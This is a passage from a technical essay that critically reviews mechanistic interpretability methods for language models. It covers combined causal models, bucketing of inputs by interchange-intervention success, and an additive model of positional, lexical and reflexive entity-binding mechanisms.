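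These layer scores can't quite show that the numbers have been added. The trivial model scores perfectly even at layer 1, where the numbers are still separate. A 256-dimensional subspace can hold X, Y and Z separately, and swapping all three has the same effect on the answer as swapping their sum. Likewise, swapping both X and Y has the same effect as swapping X + Y. The better evidence that X and Y have been added is that neither can be swapped alone any longer.

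At layer 7, the greedy assignment used thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At the three higher thresholds, combinations covered more inputs than their members did separately. This was true of X or Y combined with X + Y, of Z with Y + Z, and of Z with X + Z. The combination of all the non-trivial hypotheses was the strongest. At 0.8, single and combined models did about equally well.

The mixtures at layer 7 mostly combine different stages of one calculation. If some inputs fit "X is separate" and others fit "X and Y have been added", the network may be further through the calculation for the second group by that layer. This is a more ordinary kind of difference than the one in the illustration, where the network chooses its order of addition based on the size of X.

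Part of the improvement follows from the procedure. The first cell is the largest that any member of the combination could fill, and later rounds can only add inputs. A combination therefore can't be weaker than its strongest member at the same threshold, so only the size of the gain is informative.

Strength also doesn't measure how much a hypothesis explains. An input in the cell for "X is separate" counts as much as one in the cell for "X and Y have been added", even though "X is separate" may mean only that the network hasn't started adding. Strength doesn't penalize extra hypotheses either, so a researcher with a long enough list could cover nearly every input with small cells.

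### Boolean logic

The other task was to evaluate expressions such as NOT((NOT X) AND Y). Each input has three optional NOTs, either AND or OR, and a truth value for each of X and Y, so there are 2⁶ = 64 inputs. GPT-2 small again learned the task perfectly.

One way to solve it is to work from the inside out, first computing X′, the value of X after any NOT directly in front of it, and applying the outer NOT last. Another is to use De Morgan's laws to move the outer NOT inside, which turns the expression above into X OR (NOT Y). This method has an intermediate variable V, which is X′ after the outer NOT is applied. Pîslar and her co-authors turned each such quantity into a hypothesis with a single intermediate variable. They analysed layer 10, where the hypotheses' scores begin to diverge.

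| Hypotheses at layer 10 | Strength with λ = 1 | Strength with λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each hypothesis alone | 50% or less | 100% |
| X with X′, or the NOT before X with X′ | 75% | 100% |
| The NOT before X with V | 88% | 100% |

Because the task has only two possible answers, it helps to compare these seemingly large gains with what would happen if the swaps had no effect on the network.

In half of the 64 expressions, X′ makes no difference to the answer, because "X′ AND False" is always false and "X′ OR True" is always true. For these 32 inputs, the hypothesis about X′ predicts that a swap won't change the answer, so a swap with no effect always matches the prediction. The algorithm would put all 32 in one cell, with perfect faithfulness and a strength of 50%.

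The remaining 32 inputs are assigned to the hypothesis about X. X matters in all of them, so an ineffective swap passes only when base and source have the same X. X is true in 16 of them, and these can form a second perfect cell. This brings the total to 48 of 64 inputs, or 75%.

So swaps that did nothing would also produce the rise from 50% to 75%. The real swaps must have had some effect, because every hypothesis averaged at least 0.8 over all 64 inputs, while ineffective swaps would average 0.75. But that margin is small, which also makes the equal scores at λ = 0.8 less impressive. The 88% reached by the combination with V is better evidence, because two hypotheses with ineffective swaps and one cell each can't cover more than 75%.

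The two earlier papers partly guarded against this problem by requiring at least one swap that changed the answer. The evaluation graph has no such condition and gives full weight to pairs where the swap should not change the answer. The problem is much smaller for addition, where an ineffective swap would match the prediction only about 10% of the time for X and 7% for X + Y, because the swap is usually predicted to change the sum.

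### Swaps between cells

The greedy algorithm averages only over pairs inside a cell. In the five-input example, the perfect score came from four pairs: AB, AC and BC under one hypothesis and DE under the other. It left out the six pairs that link the two cells. In the illustration with three cells, the two non-trivial cells have 300 inputs each, so the average includes the 89,700 pairs inside them but omits the 90,000 pairs between them.

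Strength doesn't reflect this because it measures the share of inputs, not pairs. In the Boolean task, a cell of 32 inputs contains 496 pairs. Adding a second cell of 16 raises strength from 50% to 75% but adds only 120 pairs. The evidence for the combined model would come from 616 of the 2,016 pairs, or 31%.

It isn't obvious how to score the missing swaps, because the definition gives an odd prediction for them. In the earlier example, the base 2, 5, 1 belongs to the X + Y cell and the source 5, 3, 4 belongs to the Y + Z cell. P_XY is inactive on the source, so copying it into the base would set P_XY to ∅, and the output would be ∅ + 1, which has no value. Copying P_YZ instead should change nothing, since the base doesn't use that variable.

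A real network has some state at the place aligned with P_XY on every input, so a researcher can always copy it. If the output becomes 9, which is 5 + 3 + 1, then the network had X + Y available (or X and Y side by side) even on an input where that variable is inactive in the combined model. If the output is never 9 for such sources, the claim that the network switches becomes more credible. These swaps are among the most informative for a switching model, and checking them would require no new experiment because the evaluation graphs already include every pair of inputs.

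Assigning an input to one cell therefore doesn't show that the other mechanisms are absent. In the early layers of the addition network, X, Y and Z can each be swapped separately on nearly every input. The algorithm would still have to assign each input to just one of the three hypotheses, and the choice would be arbitrary.

### A partition without a rule

Pîslar and colleagues use the same swaps to choose the partition and to score it. The evaluation graphs contain all 1,000 addition inputs or all 64 Boolean inputs, with none held out. This favours the combined model, because the algorithm can drop any input whose swaps happened to fail.

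Selection can produce a perfect IIA on a subset of inputs even when failures are random. Suppose that one pair in ten fails at random among 64 inputs. With λ at 1, an input can join a set of *k* others only if all *k* pairs succeed, which has a probability of 0.9ᵏ. A greedy pass would still collect about 20 inputs, nearly a third of the total, with an IIA of 1. If one could draw fresh results for the same 20 inputs, about a tenth of the pairs would fail.

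The alignments raise a similar concern. For the Boolean task, DAS trained on 4,096 pairs, exactly the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form, so it had probably already trained on many of the swaps in the graph. For addition, DAS trained on 256,000 of a possible million pairs, so at least 74% of the swaps were new to the alignment. One could also test the partition on held-out swaps, by assigning each input using its swaps with half of the other inputs and scoring it on its swaps with the other half.

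Even a partition that passed this test would only list the inputs in each cell, because the definition allows any division of the inputs and the algorithm doesn't identify what the members of a cell have in common. Unlike an explanation such as "adds X and Y first when X is 3 or less", a list of 300 sums could not be applied to a new sum or refuted by one. To place a new sum, one would first have to run the swaps and see which hypothesis they support. Li and colleagues go on to learn a rule for membership from the inputs.

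A list can still show that two hypotheses succeed on different inputs, which a pair of average scores can't, and a researcher can look through it for the missing rule. The 98 examples that Geiger, Richardson and Potts found in 2020 involved only 13 of the 69 specific words in their dataset, which suggested that the hypothesis held for a related group of meanings.

A rule for assigning inputs to cells would not test whether the network switches between mechanisms. The combined model determines the cell directly from the input, and no part of the network is aligned with the choice of mechanism. If the network does select a mechanism, some internal state should encode that selection, and copying that state from a source input in another cell should make the network process the base input as it processes the source. If the cells only reflect how far the calculation has progressed by layer 7,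 there may be no such state, and the same inputs should fit a common hypothesis a layer or two later.

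## What do the inputs on which a hypothesis fails reveal?

A list of inputs that fit a hypothesis is more useful when a researcher knows what those inputs have in common and how they differ from the rest. Li and colleagues built a method around this comparison. They sort inputs into buckets, similar to the cells of a combined model, but they start with a single hypothesis and use its failures as clues to what it lacks.

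### From swaps to buckets

The first step is to keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, to rule out mistakes at the task. This discards few inputs in two of the three tasks, where the network was right more than 98% of the time.

Next they get an alignment, either by training one with DAS or by swapping the whole vector at some location in the network. The alignment then stays fixed, so if it works for some inputs and fails for others, the difference must lie in the inputs or in how the network processes them.

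Li and colleagues then take a sample of inputs and run every possible swap between them. They record the results in an interchangeability graph, which joins two inputs only if the swaps succeed in both directions, as in the 2021 search for perfect subsets. Pîslar and colleagues give half weight to a pair that works in only one direction, but here it counts as a failure. The graph's density, the share of pairs it joins, can therefore be much lower than IIA. If the density is 24%, IIA could be anything from 0.24 to 0.62, depending on how many of the other pairs work in one direction.

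To form the buckets, the researcher searches this graph for the largest group in which nearly every pair is joined, called a quasi-clique. Li and colleagues set the minimum density, the share of pairs that are joined, at 0.98 to allow for a few stray failures. In a bucket of 100 inputs, 99 of the 4,950 pairs may fail. The greedy search starts separately from each of the ten best-connected inputs, keeps adding whichever input leaves the density highest, and stops when any addition would bring it below 0.98. The largest group found becomes the target bucket. The researcher can repeat the search on the remaining inputs, and those left at the end form the "other" bucket.

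Sorting a sample of 512 inputs into buckets takes 261,632 swaps, and placing one more input would take another 1,024. The last step is therefore to train a classifier that predicts an input's bucket without any swaps. The classifier also guards against buckets that formed by chance, because nothing about a new input would predict whether it belonged to one.

The classifier needs a description of each input. This can be a label chosen by the researcher, such as the position of the item in question. It can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite an internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For the SAE features, Li and colleagues use logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, so they can identify the few features that matter.

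### A missing variable in a logic task

The method works best on the logic task from earlier, in which GPT-2 small learned to compute (A and B) or C. Each question lists six items, *t*₀ to *t*₅. A is true if *t*₂ and *t*₄ differ, B is true if *t*₀ and *t*₅ differ, and C is true if *t*₁ and *t*₃ match.

Li and colleagues deliberately started with a hypothesis whose only variable is the final answer. By Pîslar and colleagues' measure, any partition based on this trivial model would have a strength of zero. DAS found the final answer almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. It also found the earlier place, at token 77 after layer 7, where IIA was about 0.78 because it carried only C.

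A researcher who didn't know this could discover it from the buckets. If a place carries only C, a swap there replaces the base's C and leaves its A and B alone. The results then depend on whether "A and B" is true in each input:

| "A and B" in the source | "A and B" in the base | Hypothesis predicts | Network answers | Swaps that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Source's C | Source's C | 100% |
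| False | True | Source's C | True | 50% |
| True | False | True | Source's C | 50% |
| True | True | True | True | 100% |

Swaps always succeed when the two inputs agree on "A and B", and succeed half the time when they disagree. In the graph, two inputs that disagree are joined only if C is true in both. The largest group with no failures is the three quarters of inputs for which "A and B" is false.

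Li and colleagues found almost exactly this. "A and B" was false in the target bucket and true in the other. IIA was high within each bucket and low between them. They concluded that they had to split the final answer into two variables, "A and B" and C.

The aligned position supports this. The reported token numbers fit a prompt in which token 77 is the comma after *t*₃. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its state there would not depend on *t*₄ or *t*₅, which it needs for A and B, and could not hold the final answer, however well DAS scored. If this reading of the numbers is right, though, it is puzzling that Li and colleagues report a classifier result in which SAE features at the aligned position predict the buckets for new inputs, because features at token 77 could not depend on later items.

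They then repeated the procedure with "A and B" as the variable. DAS located it almost perfectly at token 81 after layer 7, and partially at token 78 after layer 5. The graph for token 78 again had two buckets with high IIA, and A was false throughout the target bucket. They took this as a sign that "A and B" should be split into A and B. In the completed hierarchy, A and B determine "A and B", which together with C determines the answer. They also searched for each variable separately and found C at token 77 and A at token 78.

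The near-perfect alignment for "A and B" also favours this hierarchy over the equivalent formula (A or C) and (B or C). DAS could use only one dimension here, so the alignment is unlikely to come from separate representations of A and B. Searching the same locations for the second formula's variables, "A or C" and "B or C", would compare the two more directly.

### Right on the bucket, wrong about the cause

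When a hypothesis leaves out a variable, the inputs can split into two buckets with high IIA within each and low IIA between them. The same pattern could also come from a network that switches between mechanisms. In the logic task, GPT-2 stores C at token 77 for every input in both buckets, and the buckets appear only because the researchers were testing for a different variable.

These explanations lead to different predictions about revising the hypothesis. If a variable is missing, adding it should make the partition unnecessary, so a hypothesis that places C at token 77 should succeed on all inputs, including swaps between the buckets. If the network switches, no single variable at that place should fit both buckets. The search found C at token 77, which supports the missing-variable explanation.

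A hypothesis can succeed on every input in a bucket and still be wrong about the mechanism behind those outputs. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model with two inputs, X1 and X2, whose output depends only on X1. If the two inputs are always equal, a high-level model that names X2 as the cause still meets the formal conditions for an abstraction. The high-level model fails only on inputs where the two differ, such as X1 = 1 and X2 = 0.

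One commenter suggests adding the condition "X1 = X2" to the explanation. The author replies that this would make the explanation's predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism.

The target bucket in the logic task is the same kind of case. When "A and B" is false, C and the final answer always have the same value. The hypothesis "this place stores the final answer, provided that 'A and B' is false" would therefore predict every swap in the bucket correctly, even though it names the wrong variable. Only inputs outside the bucket expose the mistake.

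### The middle of a list

In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesis has one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. If a source question is about the second statement, swapping in the network's internal state from that question should make it name the second person in the base list. Li and colleagues swapped the whole residual stream at the final token after layer 15, using 512 prompts. The density of the graph was 24%.

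The target bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the other bucket held questions about the six in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by plotting success against position. With the graph, researchers can find it without first guessing that position is the property to plot.

A classifier that used only the position learned the rule "first three or last". Among the inputs it selected, IIA was 90% and density was 81%. If all ten positions are queried equally often, pairs in which both inputs query one of those four positions make up 16% of all pairs, and the density among the remaining pairs is about 13%.

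A classifier using SAE features did better, with an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%. Li and colleagues infer that the network's representations encode the difference between the buckets. This is plausible, but the comparison also depends on how many inputs each classifier selects, because a stricter classifier can reach a higher IIA on a smaller bucket. As with any probe, the SAE classifier may use features that play no part in making the hypothesis work.

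The boundary between the third and fourth statements may reflect the 0.98 threshold more than any property of Gemma. In longer lists of 20 statements, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position alone accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the answers that none of their mechanisms predicted were still close to the position that the swap had introduced. This suggests that the signal for position becomes blurred in the middle while other mechanisms contribute more. A gradual change like this would also produce two buckets, because the method must assign every input to one of them.

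So the buckets suggest a different refinement here from the one in the logic task. The position variable can stay, but it needs to be less precise in the middle, and something else that the buckets don't identify has to account for the remaining answers.

### Cities and their languages

The third experiment, the search for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, produced an equally clear partition from a much worse alignment. Li and colleagues applied multi-task DAS at the last token of the city's name. This method trains the alignment so that a swap transfers the source city's language without changing the answers to questions about other attributes of the base city, such as its continent or time zone.

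After trying several layers and subspaces of up to 2,048 dimensions, they chose layer 14. IIA on held-out cities was 14.3%, as reported earlier, and only about 10% of pairs in the graph were joined. With few buckets, the search separated English-speaking cities from the rest, and with more buckets it also put Spanish-speaking cities in their own group. IIA among the remaining cities was very low.

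An SAE classifier predicted the buckets of unseen cities with 90% accuracy. At a density of 10%, the English and Spanish groups can contain at most about 45% of the cities, so always guessing "other" would be right at least 55% of the time. The classifier clearly beats that, but it needs only some trace of the language in the network's state, and it would succeed just as well if the swaps had no effect.

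Li and colleagues think these groups are coarse because language had to be separated from the other attributes. A poor alignment could also explain them. *RAVEL* (2024), the benchmark that supplied the task, introduced the multi-task version of DAS and obtained its best results with it on Llama2-7B. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, reports that DAS isolates a city's country with high accuracy in the middle layers of Gemma-2 2B. Both results come from other models, and the second concerns a different attribute, so neither shows that a better alignment for language exists in Llama-3.1-8B. However, they make it reasonable to look for one before revising the hypothesis.

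### Which buckets count as evidence?

A search that keeps whatever fits will always find something, so it helps to know how large a group would form by chance. Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2018), in *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, calculated this for graphs in which each pair of *n* points is joined independently with probability *p*. For a minimum density γ, the size of the largest quasi-clique is almost certainly one of the two whole numbers closest to

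$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln n-\ln\ln n+\ln\frac{e\alpha}{2}\right)+\frac12, \qquad \alpha=\gamma\ln\frac{\gamma}{p}+(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1-\gamma}{1-p}.$$

The result is exact only in the limit of large graphs, but in their experiments it was quite accurate for 50 or 100 points. With the 512 prompts, density of 0.24 and threshold of 0.98 from the list experiment, α is about 1.31 and the formula gives 8.1, so the largest group in a random graph would have eight or nine inputs. Questions about the first three statements and the last one should make up about 200 of the 512, which is too large a bucket to have arisen by chance.

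The group size expected by chance rises with density. The logic task would have a density of 0.72 if the place carried only C. At that density, a random graph with 512 inputs would contain a group of 27 or 28, which is still far below three quarters of the inputs.

Ruling out chance is a low bar, however, because real failures are not independent. English-speaking cities, for example, form a group because they all have the same answer. The requirement from the earlier clique searches is more demanding: a bucket should contain swaps that are supposed to change the network's answer. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, and the list questions cover all positions equally, the buckets compare as follows:

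| Bucket | Swaps that should change the answer |
|---|---|
| Logic, first pass, "A and B" false | 50% |
| Logic, first pass, "A and B" true | None |
| Logic, second pass, A false | None |
| Lists, first three statements and the last | 75% |
| Cities, English-speaking | None |

The swaps scored 90% in the list bucket, where a swap with no effect would score only 25%. This is good evidence that the swapped state carries position. In the logic task, the first bucket is also a real test, but a swap anywhere in the network would pass in the second, because every answer in it is True.

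The second pass of the logic task has the same weakness. If A is false for every input in the bucket, "A and B" is also false, so no swap should change the answer, and the evidence would have to come from the other bucket. If A is always true there, "A and B" has the same value as B, and swaps at a place that carried only A would still succeed 75% of the time. They would succeed in the half of cases where base and source agree on B, and in half of the rest, where C makes the answer True anyway. The separate search for A is therefore better evidence of its role than the buckets are.

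A simple check would be to repeat the whole procedure with a random alignment. Any buckets that still appeared would not be due to the place or variable under study.

Li and colleagues describe their method as a structured search and acknowledge that it depends on how the researcher defines the task and the candidate hypothesis. In the logic task, one classifier received the truth values of A, B and C, so the missing variables were already among the labels. With a less familiar task, someone would have to study the two buckets and think of the property that separates them.

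They also note that most of their hypotheses have a single variable, and that large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact and small errors accumulate. This is a serious constraint because the graph joins two inputs only if the swaps succeed in both directions for every variable. If each swap succeeds independently 90% of the time, the graph's density is 81% with one variable, 66% with two, and 43% with four.

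## Can several mechanisms be added into one predictive model?

After swaps in lists of 20 statements, position explained most of Gemma's answers at the two ends of the list but few in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found two more mechanisms and combined all three in a weighted model. Each mechanism adds to the scores of the possible answers, and the totals predict the network's probabilities after a swap. The paper cites Pîslar's combined causal models as its starting point, although those switch between mechanisms instead of adding them.

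The study is about binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things belong together in a text, such as Ann and the ale she loves. The prevailing view was that models do this by position, but much of the evidence came from very short lists. In *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, a set of slides about the study, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger note that a 2025 experiment by Prakash and colleagues used two models and one task, in which each text had two groups of items and every question was about the last item in a group.

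### Three ways to find an item

In "What does Ann love?", Ann is the query and the food is the target. Each mechanism stores something different on the way from one to the other:

- The positional mechanism stores the place of the query's group in the list (P). It then outputs the target from the group at that place.
- The lexical mechanism stores the query itself (L), here "Ann", and outputs the item that the text pairs with it.
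- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the target (R) and outputs that item if it occurs in the text.

On an ordinary question, all three give the right answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of inputs in which the same items appear in different places and combinations:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
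| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

The swap copies the residual stream at the final token from the source into the base. In the source, Ann is in the second group, so P is 2, L is "Ann" and R points to "pie". If the network uses P with the base list, it answers "jam", which is in the second group there. If it uses L, it answers "ale", which the base text pairs with Ann. If it uses R, it answers "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea". Each of these four answers therefore has a different explanation, and any other answer fits none of them.

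The order in which a language model reads explains why the reflexive mechanism isn't redundant. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, can only carry it from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model reaches "ale" in the first statement, it has already read "Ann", so it can store a label at "ale" marking the item as Ann's. The lexical mechanism answers a later question about Ann by searching for that label.

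"Who loves ale?" is harder. The answer is "Ann", which the model processes before "ale", so the state at "Ann" can't contain information about ale. But the state at "ale" can hold a pointer back to "Ann". The model copies this pointer from the earlier "ale" to the "ale" in the question, then to the final token, where it uses the pointer to retrieve "Ann".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention between selected tokens. When the target was the first item in its group, stopping the query from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When the target came second, accuracy was still 90% even when the query couldn't attend to any item in the list at any layer. This difference is expected, because the lexical mechanism can get its information from the question, while the reflexive mechanism has to get its pointer from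 the list.

### A pointer or a copied answer

In the example, "pie" is ambiguous because the swapped state may hold a pointer to "pie", or the network may already have computed the source's answer, in which case the swap copies that answer.

To distinguish a copied answer from a pointer, the researchers used source answers that don't occur in the base. The base has the same list as before, but the question is now about Ann, so the answer is "ale". In the source, Ann loves cod. A copied answer would make the network output "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have no match in the base list.

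In Gemma-2-2B, swapping states at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model output the missing item, but swapping them one layer later did. The model can therefore name an item that is absent from the text, so later layers probably don't simply suppress such answers. When the swap came before retrieval, the pointer's target was not in the text, so the model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the position the swap had introduced.

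The researchers chose this layer because it is the last one where a swap doesn't copy the source's answer, so it's not surprising that "cod" didn't appear. At the same layer, the model often produced source answers that were in the base list, which is more informative. Blocking attention from the final token to the target also prevented these answers, although the target was still in the text. One layer later, blocking made no difference.

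### Why position fades in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the three-way swap on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, with up to 20 groups in each text. One task involves people performing a kind of music on an instrument, and another involves objects in boxes. All nine models did these two tasks, but only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten.

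The pattern was similar throughout. The positional mechanism was strongest at the ends of the list, while the lexical and reflexive mechanisms dominated in the middle. Of those two, the reflexive mechanism had most of the effect when the target came first in its group, the lexical mechanism had most of it when the target came last, and both contributed when the target came between the other two items.

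Position became less reliable in the middle of the list as the number of groups grew. Longer lists also mean longer texts, so the researchers padded the shorter lists to the length of a list with 20 groups. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the number of words. According to the slides, accuracy on ordinary questions stayed above 98% as the lists grew. Accuracy held up because the other two mechanisms could make up for the loss of reliable position information.

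*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the blurring. It proposes that the network's state at the end of a question is the sum of a part that depends on the text and an address for the relevant fact, such as "second", that is the same in every text. If the network reads the fact with the nearest address, it will confuse addresses that lie close together. Zhou found that later addresses crowd together, while the first is the easiest to reach. The last address also has a neighbour on only one side, which may help explain why position is less blurred there.

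To test this, Zhou averaged the difference between two addresses over many texts and added the average to the model's state for a question about a new text with four facts. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the answer from the intended fact in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. The average came from texts with other names and contents, so it couldn't carry a lexical or reflexive variable for the new text. Position can therefore select an answer without the other two, at least in a short list, though much less reliably in some models than in others.

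### The equation

The weighted model gives a score to the target item in each group. If *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R* are the groups that the three mechanisms select after the swap, the score for group *i* is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the group that position selects, so it also adds something to neighbouring groups. The other two terms each add to a single group and have a separate weight for each place in the list. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The width of the bell curve depends on where it is centred in a list of *n* groups:

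$$\sigma(i_P)=\alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2+\beta\,\frac{i_P}{n}+\gamma.$$

The swap in the example has *i_P* = 2, *i_L* = 1 and *i_R* = 3. Suppose the network then gives "jam" 40%, "ale" 35%, "pie" 20% and "tea" 5% (these figures are invented). If σ is 1, the curve's height is 0.399 at its centre, 0.242 one group away and 0.054 two groups away.

1. Only position affects "jam" and "tea". "Jam" is eight times as probable, so its score must be higher by ln 8 = 2.079. Dividing by the difference in height, 0.345, gives a positional weight of 6.03.
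2. With that weight, position alone would put "jam" 0.946 ahead of "ale". The actual lead is ln(40/35) = 0.134, so the lexical mechanism must add 0.81 to "ale".
3. Position would also put "jam" 0.946 ahead of "pie", but the actual lead is ln 2 = 0.693. The reflexive mechanism adds the remaining 0.25.

| Item | Position | Lexical | Reflexive | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0 | 2.27 | 35% |
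| jam | 2.40 | 0 | 0 | 2.40 | 40% |
| pie | 1.46 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.71 | 20% |
| tea | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 5% |

The lexical mechanism accounts for much less than the full 35% for "ale". Position alone would give "ale" 20%, because the first group is next to the second.

The fit is exact, but three weights can always fit three ratios. We can test the equation by using the same weights to predict another swap. Suppose the base question is about Joe, and the source has Ann and her pie in the fourth group. Position now selects "tea", while the other two mechanisms still select "ale" and "pie". If σ is still 1, the equation predicts 55% for "tea", 27% for "pie", 11% for "ale" and 7% for "jam", but the network's actual probabilities could easily be different.

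The bell curve also lets the model use one positional weight for the whole list. If the curve has the usual form, its area is fixed, so a wider curve is also lower. With a weight of 6, position adds 2.4 to its preferred answer when σ is 1, but only 0.8 when σ is 3. A lexical weight of 2 is smaller than the positional contribution in the first case and larger in the second. The balance between mechanisms can therefore differ between the ends and the middle of the list without a separate rule for switching between them.

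### How well it predicts

For the main test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B on the music task with 20 groups. Each of the three mechanisms can select any of 20 places, which gives 8,000 combinations. They ran 150 swaps for each combination, or 1.2 million in total, and averaged the resulting probabilities for each combination. A good fit therefore describes the typical swap, but not necessarily every swap. They used 70% of the 8,000 distributions to learn the equation's 44 parameters, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test.

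The Jensen-Shannon similarity (JSS) on the music task was as follows:

| Model | Target first | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with measured positional scores (oracle) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All three, with position adding to one group only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
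| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Position only, with probability 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The most convincing evidence for the separate mechanisms is in the fifth and sixth rows. When the target comes first in its group, the lexical mechanism should be impossible, and leaving it out lowers the score by only 0.01, while leaving out the reflexive mechanism lowers it by 0.26. When the target comes last, the score drops by 0.19 without the lexical mechanism and by 0.02 without the reflexive one. When the target is in the middle, the question names one item on each side of it, as in "What music did Mary play on the guitar?", so both mechanisms can work, and removing either one lowers the score moderately. This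 pattern is what one would expect from the direction of attention, and the equation does not force it, since the weights can take any value.

The rows for the lexical mechanism alone and the reflexive mechanism alone are less useful. Both sometimes score far below a uniform guess, although setting either mechanism's weight to zero would produce a uniform guess. They appear to put nearly all their probability on one answer, so it isn't quite fair to compare them with the positional mechanism, which spreads its probability over a bell curve.

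The same goes for the headline comparison, in which the full model averages 0.95 and the prevailing view 0.44. The full model adds two mechanisms and also spreads position over neighbouring groups. Spreading position first raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76, and adding the mechanisms then raises it to 0.95. Adding the mechanisms first raises the average to 0.85, and spreading position contributes the last 0.10. The gain from mixing mechanisms is therefore 0.19 or 0.41, depending on the order, which is considerable in either case.

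A uniform guess scores 0.50 on average, so a high score was not easy to get. The full model covers about nine tenths of the distance between this guess and a perfect score. The 0.50 average also indicates that the averaged answers are uncertain, because a uniform guess would score only about 0.15 against a network that always put all its probability on one of 20 answers.

The oracle keeps the learned lexical and reflexive terms but replaces the bell curve with the positional scores measured in the network. Its JSS is only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the full model's, so a bell curve seems to describe the positional signal well. However, JSS understates the difference. On one version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises a model more heavily for giving too little probability to answers that the network gives, the full model's error was between 0.17 and 0.26 and the oracle's was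 between 0.08 and 0.14. Using the measured positional scores removes more than a third of this error, and about half when the target isn't first.

The held-out distributions test whether the contributions add up. Each lexical weight applies to 400 of the 8,000 combinations, of which about 280 would be in the training data. A test combination therefore uses weights that have already been fitted, but in a new arrangement, like the second swap in the hand-fitted example. The equation has 44 parameters and 5,600 training distributions, so memorisation isn't a serious worry. But the test doesn't show that weights fitted on one task would work on another, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues refitted the equation for each new task or model.

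Those fits were also good, scoring 0.93 to 0.95 for Gemma-2-2B on a task about sports and 0.92 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B on music and sports. The mechanisms differed in importance between the two models, though. With the target first, leaving out the reflexive mechanism lowered the music score from 0.94 to 0.86 in Qwen, compared with a drop from 0.95 to 0.69 in Gemma. The oracle also raised the scores more for Qwen, to between 0.97 and 0.98, so the bell curve is a rougher approximation for that model. The equation has been fitted to only these two models and two tasks, far fewer than the nine models and ten tasks behind the general pattern.

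### Where simple addition breaks down

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own measurements contradict the equation's assumption that a mechanism adds the same amount whichever groups the other mechanisms select. When the lexical mechanism selected a group close to the positional mechanism's group, the lexical contribution grew and the positional contribution shrank. When the two groups were far apart, neither mechanism affected the other. When the lexical mechanism selected a group close to the reflexive mechanism's group, the reflexive mechanism suppressed the lexical contribution.

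Some of the apparent boosting could come from addition alone. Suppose the positional weight is 6, σ is 2 and the lexical weight is 2. The bell curve adds 1.06 to a lexical answer one group away from the positional centre, for a total of 3.06. Six groups away, it adds only 0.01, for a total of 2.01. The lexical peak is higher in the first case even though neither mechanism has boosted the other. Measuring real boosting would require subtracting the bell curve first. The positional peak also shrinks, which is stronger evidence of an interaction, because adding the lexical weight to a neighbouring group would not change the positional peak's own score.

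Ignoring this lowers the equation's score by at most about 0.04 on average, because the oracle, which has the right positional scores on average but still adds the three terms, reaches at least 0.96 for every target position. But these scores are averaged over all 8,000 combinations, and the positional and lexical groups are at most two places apart in only 23.5% of them. Scores for just those combinations would show whether the loss is concentrated there.

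The additive model does account for ordinary questions. In an unmodified run, all three mechanisms select the same group, whereas a swap makes them conflict. With the weights from the hand-fitted example, position alone would give the answer it selects a 53% probability. Adding the other two mechanisms' weights, 0.81 and 0.25, to the same answer would raise this to 76%. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with the reflexive mechanism in one experiment and with the lexical mechanism in another, the network consistently gave the shared answer. This agreement is how a model whose positional mechanism is imprecise can still answer nearly every question correctly.

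### Longer texts and other architectures

Real texts rarely consist of 20 similar statements in a row, so the researchers tested Gemma-2-2B on the boxes task with filler between the groups. They wrote 1,000 filler sentences that mention nothing to keep track of. With up to 500 tokens of filler per group, the texts grew to about 10,000 tokens.

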